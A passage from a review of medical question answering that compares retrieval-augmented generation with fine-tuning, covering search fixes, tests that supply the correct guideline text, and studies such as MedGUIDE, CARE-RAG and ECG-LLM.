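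These associations do not show that citing a passage makes an answer more complete. A model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a source for it, so when statements are grouped by citation, the cited group would tend to show a gain and the uncited group a loss even if citations had no effect. The fall among statements with no retrieved evidence is more informative, because the search had finished before the model wrote anything. It suggests that irrelevant passages displaced facts the models would otherwise have included. To confirm this, researchers would have to change the passages while keeping the question the same, as in tests that supply the correct text.

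### Effects on accuracy

The annotators also checked whether each statement in an answer was correct, which Kim and colleagues call factuality. With retrieval, the share of answers without any factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. With 200 questions, these drops amount to 12 answers and two answers, so chance could explain much of them. Annotators also agreed less about factuality than about the other judgements. Their agreement score was 0.51 for factuality, 0.74 for completeness and 0.93 for matching citations to passages, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

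The evidence that retrieval failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. On the full collection from which the exam cases came, conventional RAG changed GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 70.5% and lowered Llama's from 49.4% to 45.8%. In *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, four open models also scored better without retrieval on automated measures of answer quality. Manes and colleagues found that retrieval reduced the number of statements that contradicted the doctors' answers but also lowered completeness by roughly 5%.

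Llama's accuracy depended more than GPT-4o's on whether the cited passage was relevant. Llama's statements were correct 93.8% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.5% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

A retrieved passage can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without it. In one exam case, a patient's level of the hormone prolactin was 28 ng/mL. Without retrieval, GPT-4o judged this normal. With retrieval, it judged the level abnormal after receiving a passage that put the upper limit at 25 ng/mL, a limit that did not fit the case. Guidelines that set different thresholds for different groups of patients could cause the same error.

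A retrieved passage can also change how a model interprets a question. One patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, both models correctly described how long symptoms last. With retrieval, they described the length of the flu season, probably because the search had returned passages about flu trends across the population.

### Query reformulation and evidence filtering

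Kim and colleagues tested one fix for the search and another for the selection of evidence. In the first, query reformulation, the model answers the question step by step before any search, and the system uses this reasoning as the search query instead of the original question. For a long case, the reasoning should leave out incidental details and name the likely diagnosis. For a short question, it should add medical terms that the patient did not use. On one set of exam questions, this raised the share of retrieved passages judged relevant from 13% to 32%. The group's own filtering model judged relevance, so these figures are less reliable than the annotators' ratings. If the model's first answer is wrong, the search could also favour passages that support the mistake.

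The second repair, evidence filtering, removes passages before the model writes its final answer. Llama 3.1 8B did this poorly without fine-tuning, and so did GPT-4o, which kept only 32% of the relevant passages. The group therefore used the annotators' labels to fine-tune Llama on 3,200 question-passage pairs, training it to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the passage contained supporting evidence. In cross-validation, which tests the filter on pairs it was not trained on, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant, compared with 22% of the search results. But it kept only 66% of the relevant passages, and with a guideline, a discarded passage could contain the exception that applies to the patient.

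The filter also blurs the distinction between retrieval and fine-tuning, because the system depends on supervised training with expert labels even though the answering model keeps its original weights.

The group tested the repairs on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions, using up to 500 from each. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, in per cent, when the search returned 32 passages.

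| Question set | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | RAG with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 63.6 | 74.0 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 73.8 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical subjects) | 62.0 | 64.2 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 18.0 | 21.8 |

The largest gain over no retrieval was 12.0 points, on MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medicine. Conventional RAG with 32 passages accounted for 9.2 of those points. The repairs mattered most on MedQA, where they turned conventional RAG's loss relative to no retrieval into a gain. The combined system was also less sensitive than conventional RAG to the number of passages. Replacing MedCPT with a keyword search or a newer embedding model did not consistently improve accuracy across the five sets, but adding the repairs to those searches usually did.

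GPT-4o gained less. The combined system raised its accuracy by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 points on MedXpertQA, where experts average about 42%. It did not improve accuracy on the other three sets, where GPT-4o already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval.

The 2026 revision extends the evaluation to nine models and adds dermatology records and cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. Its result for GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, is the most relevant to current systems. GPT-5.4 lost accuracy with conventional RAG, and with both repairs it did no better than without retrieval. For a strong model, the repairs may therefore prevent the harm from retrieval without adding any benefit.

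Kim and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that a strong model already knows most of what common medical benchmarks ask, so extra passages add little information and can still distract it. They also point out that these benchmarks rarely contain new or local guidance, so the results do not show that strong models no longer need retrieval. Questions about a hospital's own protocol, or about a recommendation issued after a model's training ended, would be a fairer test of what retrieval can add.

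*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) supports that reply with a different kind of unfamiliar material. It tests models with and without retrieved reports on rare clinical cases that guidelines do not cover. GPT-5.2 scored 56.0 without retrieval, between 74.8 and 77.0 with one report, depending on the search method, and up to 81.2 with three. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, gained between 19 and 24 points from one report, about as much as GPT-5.2. In the cardiology study by Tarabanis and colleagues, however, the stronger models had gained much less. A strong model can evidently benefit from retrieval when the documents contain information it lacks. But the benchmark covers cases outside guidelines, so its results do not show how well a model would apply an unfamiliar guideline's conditions.

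### Fine-tuning the search model

Developers can also fine-tune the embedding model used for the search. They usually train it on pairs of a query and a passage that answers it, adjusting its weights until matching pairs have more similar vectors than mismatched ones. The model that writes the answer stays the same.

*Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (2025) applied this method to imaging guidelines from the American College of Radiology (ACR). These guidelines are organised by clinical scenario, so a search has to match a doctor's description of a patient to the right scenario. General search models did this badly because the two texts often use different words. For example, a doctor might write "6 year old boy with rapid eye movement" where the guideline has "Child with isolated nystagmus". The developers fine-tuned the search model ColBERTv2 on synthetic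 patient descriptions paired with the matching scenarios. On test cases outside the training set, the correct guideline was among the first five results for 90.6% of queries and the first ten for 93.9%.

When guidelines are organised this way, a trained search helps choose the branch. The boy's age and eye movements lead directly to the text for a child with nystagmus. The answering model still has to pick the right scenario from several similar ones and check any further conditions.

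A larger study, *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* (Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026), used patient records instead of guidelines. The researchers took 400,000 documents from a German university hospital, including discharge letters and radiology reports, and had an LLM write questions about short extracts from them. They fine-tuned an embedding model on about 8.8 million question–extract pairs, then tested it on documents from other patients at the same hospital.

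The search's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the results, rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The answers changed much less. A measure of their similarity to the reference answers rose from 0.756 to 0.769 when the system could search several patients' records, and from 0.778 to 0.781 when it searched only one patient's record, as a doctor usually would. Arzideh and colleagues did not test whether the second increase could be due to chance.

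The original search model may have had little room to improve in the single-patient test, since one patient's record typically contained fewer than 30 extracts. The measure of answer quality is also insensitive to some serious errors, because an answer that names the left kidney instead of the right, or drops the "no" from "no evidence of cancer", can still closely resemble the reference answer.

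The training data contained errors too. A physician checked 200 of the generated question–answer pairs and found that 18% had an extract that did not contain the answer, and another 6% had factual errors or invalid medical reasoning. The search still improved, but Arzideh and colleagues warn that the model may have learned some false associations.

The large gain in the search score also comes from simple questions. The group needed questions with several relevant passages, so it selected those the LLM had generated more than once. This favoured generic questions such as "What is the diagnosis?". Complex questions specific to one patient rarely repeat, so the search test excluded them.

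## Tests that give the model the correct guideline text

Better search helps only if the model then uses what it finds. The most direct evidence that a model can have the knowledge it needs and still misuse it comes from tests with oracle context, where researchers supply the correct text. The remaining error in these tests ranges from under 4% of answers to more than half, depending on the model, the task, the length of the text and the grading.

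### A small test on a therapy manual

*CARE-RAG* (Potluri and colleagues, November 2025) is a benchmark based on the guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about the traumatic event. The guidelines specify what a therapist should do in each session, so a model has to follow them closely. The benchmark has 33 questions: 18 multiple-choice, 10 yes-or-no and 5 open-ended.

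Each model answered every question with each of three contexts. The correct context held the three passages that best matched the question, and clinicians confirmed that these were the right evidence. The noisy context mixed the same passages with distractors, which the researchers found by searching with a slightly altered version of the question. The misleading context replaced the correct passages with plausible ones from related sections. Each model also had to explain its answers briefly, and a judge model scored from 0 to 1 how well the context supported the explanation.

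Thirteen of the 18 models in the results table answered every multiple-choice question correctly, including the very small Gemma 2 2B. The yes-or-no questions were harder. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini did best, each scoring 90%, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80%, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 60%. The judge's scores for the explanations ranged from 0.745 to 0.903, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest despite its weak yes-or-no result.

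A psychologist certified in the therapy and a psychiatrist also reviewed the answers. Some models got all the simple control questions right, but no model answered every reasoning question correctly. For example, many models answered that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically don't give specific feedback then, though they can comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible. The right answer depends on what counts as feedback. The reviewers call this a grey area and say a model could fail the question but still respond properly in an actual session.

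The study is often a natural starting point because it separates having evidence from reasoning with it, but its numbers support few conclusions. With ten yes-or-no questions, a single answer moves the score by ten percentage points. The results table does not separate the three contexts, so it cannot show how the models did with the correct text alone. All the multiple-choice scores are multiples of 1/18, which suggests that the table covers only one context, but the paper does not identify it. Eight of the yes-or-no scores, such as 0.875, are impossible with ten questions. The text refers to 20 models, but the table has 18.

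One of those 18, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, got every yes-or-no question wrong. The judge gave its explanations the third-highest score, so the scoring program may have failed to read its answers. No model answered the questions without context, so it is unknown how many errors the passages corrected. The clinicians' review is good evidence that models make errors when given guideline text, but it doesn't show how often.

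### A benchmark of 3,200 scenarios

A much larger test came from Google in November 2026. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work whose articles, called monographs, tell doctors how to diagnose and treat each condition. Gemini 3 Flash converted 354 US monographs into structured records, each with a decision tree for treatment and lists of competing diagnoses, investigations and complications. It then wrote patients to fit single paths through the trees or single items from the lists. For example, the monograph on atrial fibrillation can yield an unstable patient who needs an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm and a stable one who needs drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots.

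The benchmark has 800 scenarios in each of four categories: treatment, differential diagnosis (working out which of several conditions a patient has), investigations and complications. A model reads the patient's description and writes a list of diagnoses and a management plan, with no options to choose from. Gemini 3.8 Flash grades the plan against a reference answer on a four-level scale. Plans with contraindicated treatments, unsafe doses or missed emergencies get the lowest grade. Plans that match the recommendation or offer a clinically appropriate alternative get the highest grade, and guideline adherence is the share of plans that get it.

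Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven Gemini models, running each scenario five times. The table gives guideline adherence, in per cent, for three of them. Here, an excerpt means one section of the structured record, such as the treatment tree.

| Text in the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 74.8 | 83.1 |
| Web search results | 71.9 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
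| Full monographs chosen by the model | 73.2 | 82.1 | 88.9 |
| Excerpts chosen by the model | 78.5 | 86.2 | 91.3 |
| Correct monograph in full | 77.5 | 87.0 | 92.4 |
| Correct excerpt | 86.1 | 93.0 | 96.2 |

Without any text, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell 16.9 points short of full adherence. If *a* is adherence without the text and *b* is adherence with it, the share of the shortfall that the text closes is

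(*b* − *a*) / (100 − *a*).

The correct monograph closed about 55% of the shortfall, and the correct excerpt closed about 77%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest of the seven models, they closed 21% and 51%. These are net figures, since the text may also have made some plans non-adherent that were adherent without it. The most dangerous errors also became less common. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of plans at the bottom level fell from 0.49% without text to 0.34% with the monograph and 0.18% with the excerpt.

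The model may have lacked knowledge in fewer than 77% of its failures. When a model wrote four plans without any guideline text and then merged them into one, adherence rose by 2.2 points on average. Merging adds no outside knowledge, so in some of the original failures the model must have left out things it knew. A guideline excerpt could correct the same omissions by serving as a checklist. Bergamaschi and colleagues caution that grading against detailed criteria rewards thorough, checklist-style answers.

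Web search helped even less than merging, adding 0.8 points on average. The model wrote a batch of queries, received the top two results for each and then answered. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned most US guidance, and search did help more with newly revised and non-US recommendations. Search and merging together brought Gemini 3.8 Flash to 84.6%, well below its result with the correct monograph.

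### Finding the right monograph

In the two conditions where the model chose which monographs to use, it was given the titles of all 354 and could pick up to five. Retrieval recall, here the share of scenarios for which it picked the source monograph, varied widely by category. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it was 97.3% for treatment, 88.8% for investigations, 88.0% for complications and 56.1% for differential diagnosis. The right title is easy to pick in a treatment scenario because the scenario usually reveals or suggests the condition. In a differential diagnosis scenario the symptoms fit several conditions, so the model has to guess the diagnosis before it can find the monograph that would help it make that diagnosis.

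The categories are equal in size, so recall was about 83% overall. If the model did as well as with the correct monograph alone (92.4%) whenever it picked that monograph, and as well as with no text (83.1%) whenever it missed, adherence would be 0.83 × 92.4 + 0.17 × 83.1, or about 90.8%. Observed adherence was 88.9%, about two points lower. Irrelevant monographs probably caused this gap, because the model picked almost four monographs per scenario and at most one was the source. The 90.8% estimate assumes that scenarios with a missed monograph were no harder than the rest.

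Allowing more monographs raised adherence but did not solve the problem. Adherence was 87.0% with a limit of one monograph, rose until the limit reached three, and then levelled off, as the extra monographs improved recall but also added competing text.

Of the four categories, treatment scenarios are the most similar to multi-step guideline questions, since each follows a path through a decision tree. Search was nearly perfect for these scenarios, but they were the hardest category for models without the guideline text, mainly because the models left out treatments specific to the patient's branch, safety checks or steps for when a first treatment fails. Bergamaschi and colleagues report adherence with the correct text only for all categories together, so it is unclear how much the text helped with treatment scenarios.

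### Errors that remained with the correct text

Gemini 3.8 Flash also sorted its own remaining errors into four types. The table gives each type as a percentage of all plans. No clinician checked the sorting.

| Type of error | Correct excerpt | Correct monograph in full |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted a first-line treatment or main investigation | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| Postponed an immediate step or treated an urgent case as routine | 1.04 | 1.58 |
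| Misapplied a subgroup rule, cut-off or contraindication | 0.82 | 1.99 |
| Omitted a secondary check or supportive measure | 0.96 | 2.55 |
| All errors | 3.83 | 7.61 |

Misapplied rules are the clearest cases of a model misusing information it has. In one scenario, a woman's blood counts are still falling 72 hours after a caesarean section. According to the monograph, a decline lasting beyond 72 hours rules out uncomplicated HELLP syndrome, a complication of pregnancy, and points to acute myeloid leukaemia. The model diagnosed persistent HELLP or a related clotting disorder and never mentioned leukaemia. It apparently gave more weight to the recent birth than to the explicit time limit in the prompt.

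Some errors in the other rows also involve a wrong branch. One patient has a compressed nerve in the lower back, with foot weakness and a reduced ankle reflex, and needs an immediate MRI. With the excerpt, the model ordered the MRI in most runs. With the full monograph, it usually postponed it because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. The table lists this error as a postponed step, so the row for misapplied rules understates how often the model followed the wrong branch.

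Other errors occurred because the "correct" excerpt lacked a necessary passage, so part of the 3.8% is due to retrieval rather than reasoning. For a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula, the model received only the section on investigations. It ordered every scan and examination that the section required but missed the antibiotics, which appear under treatment. When it received the full monograph, it included them.

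Grading errors may account for another part. Doctors rated 200 AI-written plans, and the automated grader chose the same level for 89% of them. On the simpler question of whether a plan was adherent, the grader faulted eight of the 158 plans that the doctors accepted (5%) and passed 13 of the 42 that they faulted. If it wrongly faulted plans written with the excerpt at the same 5% rate, those mistakes would outnumber all the errors in the table. It probably also missed some real errors. True agreement may be lower than 89%, because the doctors saw an earlier automated grade before giving their own, and the researchers adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 plans.

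A more basic reason to treat 96.2% as optimistic is that the excerpt and the grading criteria come from the same structured record, so a model given the excerpt has the source of the answer key. It still has to choose the right branch, but it never has to reconcile conflicting guidelines, and its wording will tend to match the reference answer. The scenarios also make choosing a branch easier, because the instructions for writing them required exact findings that settle every decision on the path. In a real hospital record, the deciding test result may be missing or hard to find in old notes. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers, which could favour habits those models share.

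### Rare cases with the correct report

*When Cases Get Rare* includes an oracle condition in which the model receives the published case report behind each question. GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% of the 639 questions correctly from memory and 89.8% with the correct report. With the report, other general-purpose models scored between 82.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 86.7% (Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning), and three models with medical training scored between 76.1% and 78.7%.

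By the formula above, giving GPT-5.2 the correct report closed 77% of its shortfall, the same share that the correct excerpt closed for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.2 still made far more errors (10.2% against 3.8%) because it started with far more.

These questions differ from guideline questions because a case report describes what one team did for one patient and gives no rule for others. Each question recounts the case up to a decision and asks for the next step. A model rewrote the details, for example by changing the patient's age or adding an unrelated illness, so that the question no longer matched the report word for word. Eight doctors then rated the questions, and the benchmark includes only those they found realistic and correctly answered. To score well, the tested model has to recognise the same clinical problem despite the changed details and find the matching point in the report.

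Another model sorted the errors that models made when given the correct report. For four of the strongest models, including GPT-5.2, the most common error was answering a different question from the one asked, which made up more than 40% of their errors. These answers typically combined several treatments or went on to later steps.

This is more serious in some examples than in others. One patient is bleeding from a damaged artery in the chest wall, and the reference answer is to arrange emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The model recommended urgent angiography followed by embolisation, which blocks the bleeding vessel. The grader marked this as wrong because embolisation comes after the step in question, though few doctors would say the model had failed to understand the report.

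In another case, the model named the right drug but left out hospital readmission and a repeat brain scan. In a third, it answered "conversion surgery" where the reference specified removal of part of the jejunum.

Two other examples show real misreadings. In one, a child had a blocked coronary artery after a heart procedure, and doctors had already examined the vessel from inside with an imaging probe. The model recommended ultrasound from inside the vessel as the next step, instead of the CT scan in the report. In the other, a catheter was in place in a blocked leg artery, and the next step was to inflate a balloon to hold it steady. The model skipped to the step after that, pushing a wire through the vessel wall. Both answers confuse what has already happened with what should come next. The same error could matter in guidelines that set out a sequence of treatments.

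### Whole guidelines, excerpts and searched passages

In the Google benchmark, all seven models did better with the correct excerpt than with the full text of the correct monograph. The difference was 3.8 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.6 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Most of the extra errors with the full text came in scenarios that the model handled correctly with the excerpt. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute these errors to competing branches, since a full monograph also contains rules for milder cases, more severe cases and other patient groups. Format may also have contributed, because the excerpt was a structured record and the monograph was mostly prose. In the hepatitis C study described earlier, restructuring a guideline alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy considerably.

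Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in the Middle* that models of that period used information less reliably when it was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end. The back pain example suggests a different problem, in which the model finds a rule that resembles the right one but applies to another group of patients.

Long contexts seem to hurt smaller models most. On guideline questions, *RAG-X* reports that Qwen2.5 7B gave worse answers with a long context than with no guideline text. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that models tested on patient records did better with only the relevant content than with the full notes. Full notes still worked better for questions about how a patient's condition changed over time, which depend on information from many places.

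One comparison seems to show the opposite. In *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 52 questions about a guideline on concussion in children. They supplied either the whole guideline or the three or five recommendations that best matched the question, then measured what share of the required recommendations the answer cited. With the whole guideline, the answers cited all the required recommendations and nothing irrelevant. They cited 36.0% of the required recommendations with three retrieved recommendations and 47.3% with five. A typical answer took about 45 seconds with the whole guideline, compared with 25 seconds with retrieved recommendations.

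The low figures come largely from the limit on the number of passages. With three retrieved recommendations, everything the model cited was required. If it cited all three each time, a typical question required about eight recommendations, since three is 36% of about eight. The results with five retrieved recommendations give the same estimate. A perfect search would then have found at most about 60% of the required recommendations with a limit of five, and fewer with a limit of three.

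The perfect score for the whole guideline is also less impressive than it looks. Issaoui and colleagues decided which recommendations each question required by starting from the answers of an earlier version of their chatbot and applying clinicians' corrections. If that version worked much like the whole-guideline system, the two would tend to cite the same recommendations, which could inflate the score. Citing a recommendation is also easier than applying it to a patient.

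The two sets of results are compatible. An excerpt beats the full text when someone has already checked that it contains what the question requires, but when the excerpt comes from a search, the full text may be safer, depending on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better with the full text of the correct monograph (92.4%) than with excerpts it chose itself (91.3%). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did better with its own excerpts (78.5%) than with the full monograph (77.5%), even though it must sometimes have missed the right section. The weaker model apparently lost more from having to find the relevant branch in a long text than from an imperfect search.

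### Why the remaining gap differs

Model strength explains part of the variation. In the Google benchmark, which uses the same task and grader for both models, 13.9% of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's plans did not adhere to the guideline even when the model was given the correct excerpt, compared with 3.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B, a small model, reached the right conclusion in 83.2% of cases on a decision-path benchmark when it applied the guideline itself, and in 96.3% when program code applied the rules.

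Medical training does not seem to compensate for a weaker base model. The three medical models in the rare-case benchmark made the most errors when given the correct report, and a larger share of their errors came from failing to extract or use its information. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on questions based on cancer decision trees. All the medical models it tested did poorly regardless of size, perhaps because most were built on older general models that are worse at following instructions.

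The task matters at least as much. When a question asks for something the guideline states outright, the correct passage can remove nearly all error, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the oral cancer benchmark. Correct text helped much less in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), which tested seven models on questions that arise while a patient carries out a care procedure. On average, 68% of answers were unacceptable when the models had only the interaction so far, 63% when they also had a description of the procedure, and 55% when the postoperative-care handout was added as well. The best model still failed on 39%. A handout that explains the procedure correctly may not show which step the patient has reached or whether the question can be answered yet. Adding the description of the procedure also appeared to increase the number of premature answers.

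Grading can change the size of the gap even when the models behave the same way. Strong models tend to add further tests and treatments to an answer. This habit is the largest source of error in the rare-case benchmark, where the grading requires one specific next step. It lowers scores only slightly in the Google benchmark, where the criteria penalise omissions more heavily than additions. The angiography answer that failed in the rare-case benchmark might well have earned the top grade under Google's rules. GPT-5.2's 10.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 3.8% are therefore not comparable rates of faulty reasoning. Both graders also score only the final answer, as in the earlier comparisons with and without retrieval.

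## Head-to-head comparisons of retrieval and fine-tuning

Models still make errors when the correct guideline text is in the prompt, so fine-tuning might work better than retrieval. The cleanest way to compare them is to test four versions of one model on the same questions: unchanged, fine-tuned, with retrieval, and with both. Most studies leave out a version or change something else at the same time, which partly explains why published rankings of the two methods disagree.

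A comparison is fair only if it meets several conditions:

- The training material and the document store cover the same content. Otherwise one method may win because it had more information.
- Every version gets the same instructions, apart from the retrieved text.
- The test questions do not come from the same source as the training examples.
- The scores measure whether an answer is correct, not how closely its wording matches a reference.

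Even a fair comparison says little about multi-step guideline questions if it only asks for facts.

### Training on raw text

The best-known early comparison, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), is fair by most of these standards. It compared continued pretraining with conventional RAG on three open models of 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Orca 2), using the same Wikipedia passages for both methods. The questions came from an existing exam-style set and covered anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory. However, the researchers deliberately chose these subjects because the questions are short and need little reasoning.

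RAG scored higher than continued pretraining in 28 of 30 comparisons. On anatomy, for example, Mistral 7B scored 55.6% with neither method, 57.0% after continued pretraining and 68.1% with RAG. The RAG score somewhat overstates the benefit because it is the best of five results with different numbers of retrieved passages. The other four ranged from 61.5% to 64.4%, still well above the score for continued pretraining.

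The gap was much wider for new information. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 910 questions from Wikipedia passages about US events between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Mistral 7B went from 48.1% to 50.4% with fine-tuning and to 87.5% with retrieval. Llama 2 got worse with fine-tuning, falling from 35.3% to 21.9%. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers added ten paraphrases of each passage, which brought Mistral to 58.8% and Llama 2 to 39.2%. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on many different wordings of a new fact before it can use it. Retrieval also had an advantage because each question came from a single passage in the store.

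MedGUIDE, a cancer benchmark by Li and colleagues, offers a similar comparison on questions that follow decision paths. It uses 55 decision trees from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US group of cancer centres. GPT-4o listed every path through each tree, and a range of language models wrote patient cases to fit them. The answer options are the endpoints of the patient's tree, so each wrong option would be right for a different patient. Li and colleagues tested models on 7,747 of these questions, with and without the correct tree in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven models.

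| Model | No guideline | Correct tree in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4 | 77.5 |
| o4-mini | 60.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 67.1 |
| Meditron 70B | 25.3 | 49.0 |
| Meditron 7B | 17.0 | 29.2 |

One question describes a 16-year-old with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose lung metastases have disappeared after treatment. The guideline's decision tree branches according to how the metastases responded, and for a complete response it lists whole-lung radiation as an option to consider. Without the tree, GPT-4.1 chose further chemotherapy with only palliative surgery. With the tree, it followed the branches and chose correctly. Retrieval can therefore correct an answer to a multi-step question when the model lacked the rule.

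The researchers also continued pretraining some of the models on the 55 trees for eight passes, then tested them without a tree in the prompt. Most improved only slightly. Meditron 7B nearly doubled its score but still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong.

Both methods used the same trees. Finding the right one was easy, and a small classifier trained by Li and colleagues did so for 98% of validation cases. The fine-tuning, however, was weak. Its training data presented each tree in only one wording and never showed a tree applied to a patient. Results from Ovadia and colleagues suggest that one wording is not enough. The comparison is therefore evidence only against this kind of fine-tuning.

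Many errors also remained when the tree was in the prompt. By the formula used earlier, the tree closed 37% of GPT-4.1's shortfall, whereas the correct excerpt closed 77% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's in the Google benchmark. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty questions. Six annotators rated 500 of the questions, and a model trained on their ratings helped filter the rest. Li and colleagues describe the annotators as medical experts, but one was a third-year medical student and the others came from programmes in biology, genetics and epidemiology. One sample question gives away its answer by stating that the plan is to start arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy before asking what the next step in consolidation therapy should be.

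### Training on question–answer pairs

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested all four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from patients recovering from surgery. Two clinicians wrote 600 question–answer pairs. The researchers used 450 to train a small adapter and 150 to choose settings. The retrieval system searched about 360 pages of patient-education material and added 20 chunks to the prompt.

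Of the 150 test queries, 100 were routine questions on subjects such as pain, drains, diet and stitches, 20 described emergencies, and 30 were unrelated to surgery, which the model was supposed to decline. Three clinicians graded the answers without knowing which version had written them. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Queries | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | RAG | Fine-tuned with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
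| Postoperative, including emergencies (120) | 85.0 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 96.7 |
| Unrelated to surgery (30) | 0 | 100 | 90.0 | 100 |
| All (150) | 68.0 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 97.3 |

Both methods scored far higher overall than the unchanged model, mostly because they correctly refused more queries. The fine-tuned version gave 37 more correct responses, 30 of which were refusals. RAG gave 35 more, of which 27 were refusals. The unchanged model received only the question, while the other three versions also had instructions on when and how to decline. The 50 emergency and unrelated queries had also appeared word for word in the validation set. Prabha and colleagues acknowledge both problems and attribute the refusal results mainly to the instructions.

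On the 120 postoperative queries, fine-tuning and RAG differed by a single answer, and only the version combining them was significantly better than the unchanged model. Some of its advantage could come from the instructions, because the researchers did not test the instructions alone.

The training pairs, the document store and the reference answers all came from the same patient-education material. This makes the comparison between the two methods reasonably fair, although RAG had access to all 360 pages and training covered only what was in 450 pairs. It is less fair to the unchanged model, which may have learned different but acceptable advice. The test questions also resembled the training questions. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same, routine test questions averaged 0.82 against their closest training question, about as close as the training questions were to one another.

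Exam questions gave a different result. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models of 4 billion parameters on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, asking each question three times. Fine-tuning on medical material raised accuracy significantly, but RAG did not. According to the study, RAG usually helps more when the document store closely matches the source of the questions, as it did in the postoperative test. When a question describes a whole patient, a small model may also gain more from broad medical training than from a few retrieved passages. The result concerns general medical knowledge, so it does not show that fine-tuning on a guideline works better than putting the guideline in the prompt.

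### Training and test questions from the same source

*ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025), a study of electrocardiography (the recording of the heart's electrical activity), shows how much the source of the test questions can affect the ranking of retrieval and fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on question–answer pairs that Llama 3.3 70B wrote from a collection of specialist literature, and they used the same literature as the document store for RAG. Llama 3.3 70B also wrote multiple-choice questions for the test from this literature, using a similar prompt. The researchers kept the training examples out of the test, but a test question could still come from a document that had been used to write training examples.

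The study then added 40 complex questions from outside this process, such as ones asking how different characteristics are related. A cardiologist wrote the questions and graded the answers. The table compares these results with accuracy on 534 expert-checked multiple-choice questions and with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. "Joint first" means no statistically significant difference from the best model. The researchers did not test fine-tuning and retrieval together.

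| Model | Multiple choice, % correct | Word overlap | Cardiologist's complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 73.0 | 0.354 | Lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 84.3 | 0.406 | Lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RAG | 85.0 | 0.348 | Joint first |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unchanged | 81.5 | 0.385 | Joint first |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 88.2 | 0.427 | Lower |
| Llama 3.1 70B with RAG | 86.5 | 0.256 | Joint first |
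| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.7 | 0.366 | Joint first |

On the multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning and retrieval helped by similar amounts, and the fine-tuned 70B model scored highest. On the cardiologist's questions, both fine-tuned models gave more completely wrong answers than their unchanged versions. Retrieval raised the 8B model to the level of the unchanged 70B model on these questions. Ahrens and colleagues think the training pairs were too simple and too similar to prepare the models for questions in a different form.

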